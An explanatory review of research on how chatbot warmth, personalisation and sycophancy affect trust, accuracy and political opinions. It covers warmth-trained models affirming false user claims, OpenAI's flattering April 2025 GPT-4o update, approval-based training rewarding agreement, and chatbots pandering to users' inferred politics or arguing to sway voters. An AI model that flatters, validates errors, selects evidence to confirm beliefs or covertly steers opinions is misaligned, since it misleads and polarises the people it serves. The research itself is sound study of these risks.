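Developers can also make a chatbot seem more personal by letting it remember the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people. They spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for relationship advice, on topics such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from previous days. Another group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life and character.

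People in all three groups felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each session, and their ratings of its competence rose at nearly the same rate. Personalisation had no detectable effect on either rating. Average closeness was 4.16 with the chatbot without memory, 4.18 with the one with memory and 4.22 with the one that had the profile, even though people noticed that the last two had more information about them.

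Personalisation may even have put people off at first. After the first session, users of the personalised chatbots were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take the advice, although the gap narrowed later. One of those chatbots had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day, only an instruction to personalise, so the wording of that instruction may explain some of the difference.

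On the last day, the researchers tested for blind reliance. The chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. Those with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible ideas than other participants did. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, but Akbulut and colleagues had not planned that comparison and treat it as exploratory.

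The growth in closeness is harder to interpret than the lack of a personalisation effect. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without one. The results also exclude the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out. Still, if familiarity does build trust, a developer would gain more from getting people to come back every day than from having the chatbot remember personal details about them. After the five days, participants said they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

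### The same arguments in four styles

None of this shows that a trusted chatbot is more convincing. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether it is by changing a chatbot's manner while keeping its arguments the same. The study used a fictional story so that nobody could already have an opinion about it. In the story, a city called Harborview plans a system of flood barriers, and a group of experts recommends setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, read the experts' assessment, decided whether to approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

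They then talked to an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With everyone, it used the same set of arguments, written by the researchers, that the experts were exaggerating the risks. It was not supposed to disagree with the experts openly or tell people what to decide. Participants worked through a list of suggested questions, could add their own, and then made both judgements again. The city and its barriers were fictional, so neither side was right.

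The assistants differed only in style. The plain one answered in one sentence, followed by three bullet points and a closing line. The warm one added emojis and praise such as "Great question". The tailored one said it would explain things using the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. A fourth version was both warm and tailored.

| Style of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget | Average trust in the assistant's honesty and lack of bias (1 to 7) |
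|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 | 60% | 5.09 |
| Tailored | 4.4 | 54% | 4.80 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 58% | 4.87 |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 | 56% | 4.79 |

The plain assistant weakened people's confidence in the experts the most. After adjusting for differences between participants, Yazan and colleagues estimate that warmth alone reduced the assistant's persuasive effect by 7.7 points, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6. But the plain assistant's lead over the assistant that was both warm and tailored was only 3.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a plain assistant can be more persuasive than one that is only warm or only tailored, but it doesn't show that a plain assistant is the most persuasive of all.

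Even the clearer differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the negative effect of warmth runs from about 1 to 14 points. With around 100 people per style, the study had a good chance of detecting only effects somewhat larger than the ones it found, and significant effects in studies of that size tend to be overestimated. A repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller negative effect, but would be less likely to find a large benefit.

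After the chat, 57% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it. The rate of switching to rejection was between 54% and 60% for every style, and the differences were well within chance. A change of a few points in confidence may be too small to alter a yes-or-no choice. The study had no group that reconsidered the budget without the assistant, so some people might have switched anyway. But reconsidering alone would hardly explain why so many people moved in the direction the assistant argued for.

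More than half of the people who had originally approved sided with an unfamiliar chatbot against a panel of experts, whether or not the chatbot was friendly. They were easier to persuade because they had nothing at stake and no earlier opinion to defend, and because the chatbot spoke last.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for why the friendlier versions were less persuasive, none of which they tested. Praise and personal references may look like salesmanship and put people on their guard. Emojis may make an adviser seem less competent on a serious subject. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and analogies from someone's hobby may have diluted the case because they are irrelevant to a flood budget. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making it less persuasive. Perhaps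 personal references suit a warm manner but seem out of place in an impersonal one.

### When warmth helps a wrong answer

The same three researchers found some evidence that warmth matters when people look up facts. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Half of the participants saw plain answers, while the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional language, beginning with "Amazing question!". Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

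When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were roughly twice as high with the warm version as with the plain one. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the plain version would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. If this result is right, warmth does the most harm when users need to be sceptical.

The evidence is weaker than that example suggests. When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth did not detectably reduce the number of correct answers people gave. This is compatible with the increase in agreement, because each question had four options and a person who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still choose another wrong answer. But the increase in agreement was not statistically significant across all questions together. The analysis also adjusted for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, which they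 judged after seeing its answer. If the friendly tone affected that judgement, the adjustment could have distorted the estimate. Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as subconscious, but they did not measure whether people were aware of it.

Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for every question, while 63 never opened any. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. A friendly tone might therefore have a greater effect on people who never check, though the study was too small to tell.

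### Liking a chatbot and following its advice

People's ratings of a chatbot do not reliably predict whether it will influence them. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Europe chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. They created eight personalities by making the chatbot optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Afterwards, each participant received an imaginary €10 and chose how much to donate.

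The amounts of money raised did not differ significantly between the eight chatbot personalities. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less than the optimistic ones, considered them less competent and felt worse after talking to them. Yet the pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more money, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Within the whole group, though, people who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, with each extra point of trust associated with about €0.97 more in donations. The comparison between personalities gives no support to the idea that a fundraiser would raise more by making its chatbot more likeable. People who are inclined to give may think better of whoever asks them, so trust and generosity could rise together without one causing the other. The same doubt applies to many surveys in which people who trust chatbots also report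 relying on them.

The experiment changed the chatbots' stories as well as their tone. The pessimistic chatbots talked about loss and death, and the optimistic ones told success stories, so the sad stories may have made up for the money lost through the gloomy tone. The personalities also did not always come across as intended. In a separate test, people recognised whether the chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive only 59% of the time.

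*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) separated style from content more cleanly. In the study, 240 American investors ranked three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. An assistant then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it in advance, and the investors ranked the companies again. All versions of the assistant used the same market data and the same stages of argument.

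For half of the investors, the assistant matched its style to their personality. An extravert, for example, got livelier language with exclamation marks and emojis. Independently of this, half got arguments tailored to details such as their age, income, household and values. The assistant might tell someone who valued security that a company with steady profits suited them.

When the assistant connected its arguments to investors' lives, 59% of them revised their ranking, compared with 35% without this personalisation, and they moved further towards the assistant's choice. Matching the style made a smaller difference, with 53% revising their ranking compared with 41%. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The study can't rule out a modest effect of style, but its evidence for the effect of personal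 circumstances is much stronger.

Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how much people trusted or liked the assistant, or how intelligent they thought it was. But the arguments about people's own lives did influence them more, even though they recognised that influence. An assistant can therefore gain influence without a rise in trust that a customer survey would detect.

Tailoring seems to help when it gives people a reason they can use in their decision. This may explain why the result differs from that of the flood-barrier experiment, where tailoring on its own made the assistant less persuasive. Income and age are relevant to how much investment risk a person should take, but an interest in gardening is irrelevant to a city's flood budget, even if the assistant compares flood barriers to hedges.

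Older research also distinguishes between liking a system and being persuaded by it. Rahman and colleagues describe research by Ruijten in which a dominant system persuaded people more, although they liked it less. Matching the system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of it but didn't make it more persuasive.

### Warmth, neutrality or the arguments?

Researchers have three main ideas about what gives a chatbot its authority. One is that human warmth works as a shortcut to trust. This idea draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986. According to the model, people weigh a message's arguments when they are able and motivated to think about it. Otherwise they go by surface cues, which can include how friendly or familiar the source seems. Warmth should then matter most when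 people can't easily judge the content.

People agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, which fits this prediction because few people know about South America's plant biodiversity. A 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, which *The Decision to Verify* discusses, also fits, because people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. The flood-barrier experiment fits poorly. Its participants knew nothing about the subject, so they should have relied on warmth, but the warm assistant did worse than the plain one. The unchanged trust in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' game is also evidence against the shortcut.

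A competing explanation is that people defer to a chatbot because it seems like a machine. They may assume that software has no ego, career or side to take, so its answers look neutral even when a developer has slanted them. If so, a developer seeking influence would do better to avoid human-like cues, and the plain chatbot would be the greater concern. The plain assistant's success in the flood-barrier experiment is consistent with this explanation. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which people who wanted to be accurate were persuaded more by competent but cold sources than by warm but incompetent ones.

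That support is indirect, because a brisk human expert might also have seemed competent and done as well as the plain assistant. No participants were told that the assistant was a person, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of competence from the effect of being a machine. The neutrality account also doesn't easily explain why adding personal references to a warm assistant made it less impersonal but not less persuasive.

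In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it seems human. The chatbot argued with participants about a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief that they held. Some participants were led to think they were talking to a human expert, while others knew it was an AI, and the researchers also varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell in every group, with no significant difference between groups. This suggests that the chatbot's persuasiveness did not come from seeming like an impartial machine or from human warmth.

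Other evidence on labels is mixed. In a 2020 study by Shi and colleagues, charity chatbots that people perceived as human received more donations. Here too, people may have perceived a chatbot as human partly because the conversation went well. In another study, which Rahman and colleagues cite, radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, but they relied on it just as much.

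The last and simplest explanation is that chatbots persuade people by giving them reasons. Boissin and colleagues favour this explanation, and the flood-barrier experiment supports it, because people switched at similar rates with all four versions and the arguments were the main thing those versions shared. But finding no difference between styles doesn't prove that the arguments persuaded people. To test that, researchers have to vary the quality of the arguments. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues that did this with moral advice, and people seldom adopted advice that came with bad justifications. The investors who responded to arguments about their own circumstances are further evidence, and chatbots are also more persuasive about politics when they pack in more information.

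The arguments have the best support of the three, but persuasion by argument can still be harmful. People respond to reasons that seem good, and a chatbot can supply false ones that sound as good as true ones. The flood-barrier assistant won over most of the original approvers with arguments its designers had made up about a fictional city. A developer who wanted to mislead people would therefore probably get further by choosing what the chatbot tells them than by making it sound like a friend.

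Warmth might still have a small effect. In these experiments, the effects of style were positive or negative depending on the task, so a developer couldn't count on emojis and compliments to win people over.

### Voice, companions and years of use

Nearly all of these experiments compare a friendly chatbot with one that is already rather friendly. People rated the warmth of the plain assistants at an average of 4.5 out of 7 in the flood-barrier experiment and 4.8 in the fact-checking one, both above the middle of the scale. Even a plain modern chatbot writes fluent sentences and answers what the user has just said. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding warmth, but not how much trust would disappear if chatbots answered like an old-fashioned database. Human-likeness could matter a great deal in ways that no current comparison measures.

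These studies also rely on text. A chatbot that speaks can hesitate, laugh or sound concerned, and its listeners have less time to review a claim. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that a voice or physical body may produce stronger responses than their text chatbot did. Their study also avoided sensitive subjects, and people seeking help in a crisis may respond to kindness differently from people chatting about dinner.

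Companion chatbots are even further from these conditions. Their users choose a character, give it a history and return to it, often because they want company. Volunteers assigned to talk to a cheerful chatbot for three minutes have no such relationship with it. Longer studies do find signs of attachment. In a 2025 randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, described by Akbulut and colleagues, chatbots that sought a relationship with the user affected how attached people became. People were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool when it could draw on earlier chats. Such attachment doesn't necessarily mean that people will adopt the chatbot's political views.

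Five days is also short compared with years of daily use. Trust that rises a little with each session could level off after a week, or it could keep growing until people no longer think to check what the chatbot tells them. It could also collapse after one bad piece of advice. A five-day experiment can't show which of these would happen, or whether a belief that seems unaffected by one conversation would shift after hundreds.

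A human-like manner might have its largest effect on how much people use a chatbot. In the first of the studies by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would like a more human-like AI than the one they had just talked to. In the second, people exchanged more messages with the most human-like version than with the plain one, although this may have been because the chatbot wrote longer replies. If a friendly tone made each conversation no more persuasive but led people to have twice as many, the developer would have twice as many chances to influence them. Researchers who pay people to complete a fixed number of chats can't measure this effect.

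## What happens to beliefs when a chatbot is trained to be warm?

Researchers can change a chatbot's tone while keeping its arguments the same. Developers can't do this as easily, because training a chatbot to be warmer may also change the content of its answers. Even if a friendly tone persuades nobody, the chatbot could still do harm if it also tends to agree with people's mistakes.

### How warmth training changes the answers

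Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and four that anyone can download. They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts, and compared 50 of the new replies with the originals. They then trained each model on the warm replies.

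The rewriting instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). Replies were to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", use informal language and an inclusive "we", acknowledge the person's feelings, and contain no emojis.

The original and warm models then answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, or about seven more wrong answers per 100 questions. The increase was largest in medicine (8.6 points) and smallest in general knowledge (4.9 points). The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but those figures can't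 describe a typical question.

One question was who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. A warm model apologised for an earlier mix-up that had not happened, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the chatbot, it narrowed to 5.24 points. When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was largest, at 12.1 points, when the user combined a false belief with an emotion, which is when a correction would have been most useful.

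Warmth is not the only possible explanation for these errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks:

- **General ability.** Training might have damaged the models. But the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards.
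- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After an adjustment for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points.
- **Cold training.** Any retraining on rewritten replies might have caused the errors. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on blunt, unemotional versions of the same conversations. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
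- **Warmth by system prompt.** The effect might have depended on retraining. But when the researchers left three models unchanged and only instructed them to be warm, errors often rose too, although by less and not in every test.

The cold training is the most convincing of these checks. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, the cold models would probably have learned them too.

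The checks don't show which part of warmth reduced accuracy. The instructions called for replies that validated the user's feelings, and a model may generalise from validating feelings to validating claims. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training instead on examples of kind disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. Large developers also use more elaborate training than this experiment did, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model. The result shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but the loss may not be the same in today's chatbots.

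### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

Ibrahim and colleagues measured models' answers, not what people believed after reading them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that measured the effect on users. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In one experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm some participants' views on gun control and to question others'. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. Another experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

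Short conversations with the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the chatbot that questioned them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred talking to the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they considered the questioning one highly biased.

A further experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the chatbot.

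A similar pattern appears in personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, participants read about a conflict in which most human judges thought the user was in the wrong. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves as about 62% more in the right than those who read a reply that agreed with the judges, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. When people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds, the difference was 25%.

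Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot changing people's minds. Rathje and colleagues included a control group, but their clearest results come from chatbots instructed to agree with users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the ordinary chatbots in Rathje's study had no effect on political attitudes.

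### How selective agreement can mislead a rational person

It is tempting to assume that flattery only works on vain or careless people. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that it can mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their imaginary user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

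Suppose a woman is 60% sure that cycle lanes hurt local shops, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. She thinks 80% of studies would find harm if she is right, and 40% if she is wrong. Each study that finds harm therefore doubles her odds (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and each study that finds none divides them by three (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

Suppose also that she is wrong. If a chatbot picks five studies at random, a typical selection has two that find harm and three that don't. Her odds become 1.5 × 2 × 2 ÷ 27, or 0.22, and she ends up 18% sure. If the chatbot instead picks studies as though her belief were true, a typical selection has four that find harm and one that doesn't. Her odds become 1.5 × 16 ÷ 3, or 8, and she ends up 89% sure.

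All ten studies could be genuine. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose them without regard to her opinion. If she knew that it would have chosen the same mix whatever the truth was, she would learn nothing from the studies and stay at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that this process doesn't change the average belief. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure that cycle lanes hurt shops. If 60 of them mention that idea to the chatbot and 40 mention the opposite, then after many exchanges 60 people are almost certain of harm and 40 are almost certain there is none. The average is still 60%, but hardly anyone is in doubt. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which each round of approval also encourages the user to propose a bolder version of the idea.

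Batista and Griffiths tested their account by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people naturally guess a narrower rule, such as that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then showed them more sequences. To someone who made that guess, 8-10-12 seems to confirm it, while 2-8-14 shows that it is wrong.

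| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Users of the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as users of the chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. They were five times less likely to find the rule than those who saw random sequences, yet they became more confident. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. This again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than compliments.

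The puzzle took about five minutes and involved number sequences, which few people care deeply about. The results may differ for political views, which people may hold more firmly or know more arguments against. Participants who saw random sequences were also more likely to drop out before the final rating (16%) than those who saw confirming ones (2%), which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable.

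### Evidence that users allow for flattery

The largest test of ordinary chatbots suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chose either immediately or after about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

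The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't used it, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom only 10% had expected the two sides to move that much closer and 82% had expected them to move apart.

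When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of favourable considerations rose to 77% and the gap between the two sides barely narrowed. But even this version didn't leave them further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. So flattery pulls people towards their initial leaning, but at ordinary levels the useful information in the conversation outweighs it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side, so they discount its support. The woman with the cycle lanes would also discount it if she knew how the chatbot chose its studies. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did.

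This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots push people to extremes on every subject, but it is weaker evidence about politics. Most of the decisions were unfamiliar economics problems, and people give up a new hunch about a lottery more easily than a long-held view on abortion. On political questions like abortion, the best-supported conclusion is that a chatbot told to agree can make people more extreme, while an ordinary one may have little effect in a single conversation.

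### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

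OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how training changes made ChatGPT more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

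Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the automated test results were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users were happy.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was "cold", and those who had become attached to the flattering GPT-4o wanted to keep it. OpenAI announced within about a day that it would bring GPT-4o back, and it also made GPT-5 more agreeable, according to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*.

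Later models are still sycophantic but show no sign of getting steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it, and the average had shown no significant trend since 2024. Their test covered only the first reply, so it would miss a chatbot that becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

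Longer conversations about politics are more concerning. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who had different political personas but never stated their ideology. On immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the persona. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation.

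### Agreement as a by-product of seeking approval

A chatbot can learn to agree with users' political views even if its developer has no political aim and doesn't know which issues users discuss. Suppose one user tells the chatbot that rent control works, and another says that it fails. If each is slightly more likely to click thumbs-up on a reply that supports their view, training that rewards the model for those clicks will teach it to agree with both.

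People's judgements of chatbots make this outcome likely. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Whether its personality matched theirs made little or no difference. A developer that relies on user ratings can therefore mistake a chatbot's agreement with users for competence.

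Rewarding a chatbot for the time users spend with it could have the same effect, if people return more often to a chatbot that takes their side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) blames designs that maximise engagement for chatbots' tendency to validate users. People may also turn to a chatbot more if it makes talking to friends seem like hard work. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues), which included a three-week study, reports the effect its title describes.

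The commercial incentive to make chatbots sycophantic has limits, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots, but the alternative in their study was a chatbot that openly disagreed, so the two results are compatible. People seem to want a chatbot that mostly agrees with them but not excessively, and developers may already be close to that level. If so, the market will keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now.

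### Confirming opinions and moving them

A chatbot that confirms what users already think would affect public opinion differently from one that moves them towards the developer's view. Suppose half of a country's voters rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60. If a chatbot pushed everyone 5 points further in the direction they already leaned, the groups would end up at 35 and 65. The average would stay at 50 and nobody would change sides, but the gap would grow from 20 points to 30. If the chatbot instead pushed everyone 5 points towards supporting the policy, the groups would end up at 45 and 65. The gap would stay the same, but the average would rise to 55, and in a real electorate some people just below 50 would switch to supporting it.

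Confirmation would therefore mostly make opinions harder to change and compromise harder to reach, whereas steering could change who wins a vote. But confirmation can also shift the average opinion if it affects some groups more than others, for example if one party's supporters use chatbots more.

A developer that wants its chatbot to change users' opinions has to give up some of the approval that comes from agreeing with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. With only 83 participants, the study could establish a difference only between the opposing and the balanced chatbot. The conversations in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision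 Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggest that moderates are easier to convince, while people with extreme views may hold on to them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees.

A user who favours rent control and gets a supportive answer can't easily tell whether the chatbot agrees with everybody or supports rent control whoever asks. To find out, researchers have to ask the same question while posing as users with opposite views. A sycophantic chatbot will change its answer to suit the user, while a slanted one will favour the same side each time.

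## How far can a chatbot told to persuade move political opinions?

A sycophantic chatbot mostly confirms what its users already think. To find out whether a chatbot can also change their minds, researchers give it a position to defend and have it argue with people for several minutes. In these experiments, opinions usually move by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten.

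The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and several universities. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant got one or more issues from a politically balanced list of 707. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again.

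On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position. Participants who disagreed with that position at the start moved 15.2 points. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its larger GPT-4.5. With both models, the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by a little over 10.

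That advantage may not come from the back-and-forth, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more arguments than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller American studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Candidates in three elections

People might change their minds more easily about an obscure policy than about a presidential candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge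 participants' views. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, gives the second figure as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The effect was much smaller on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot was promoting.

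These shifts are small, but the 3.9-point one is about four times the effect that researchers measured for political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A chatbot arguing about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had a double-digit effect, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). One plausible reason the shifts were smaller in the Trump experiment is that most Americans had made up their minds about him long before it, but Lin and colleagues' design can't confirm this.

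People can rate a candidate differently without changing their vote. About one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles said afterwards that they intended to vote differently, the study's senior author David Rand said, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

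### Compared with campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from older studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared campaign-style videos with chatbots directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they assigned some Americans to watch a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same proposal with a chatbot.

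The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Unlike points on an opinion scale, these figures count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 percentage points. The video meant for comparison with them was blank because of a technical fault, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier study to estimate the effect of a comparable video at 5.9 points.

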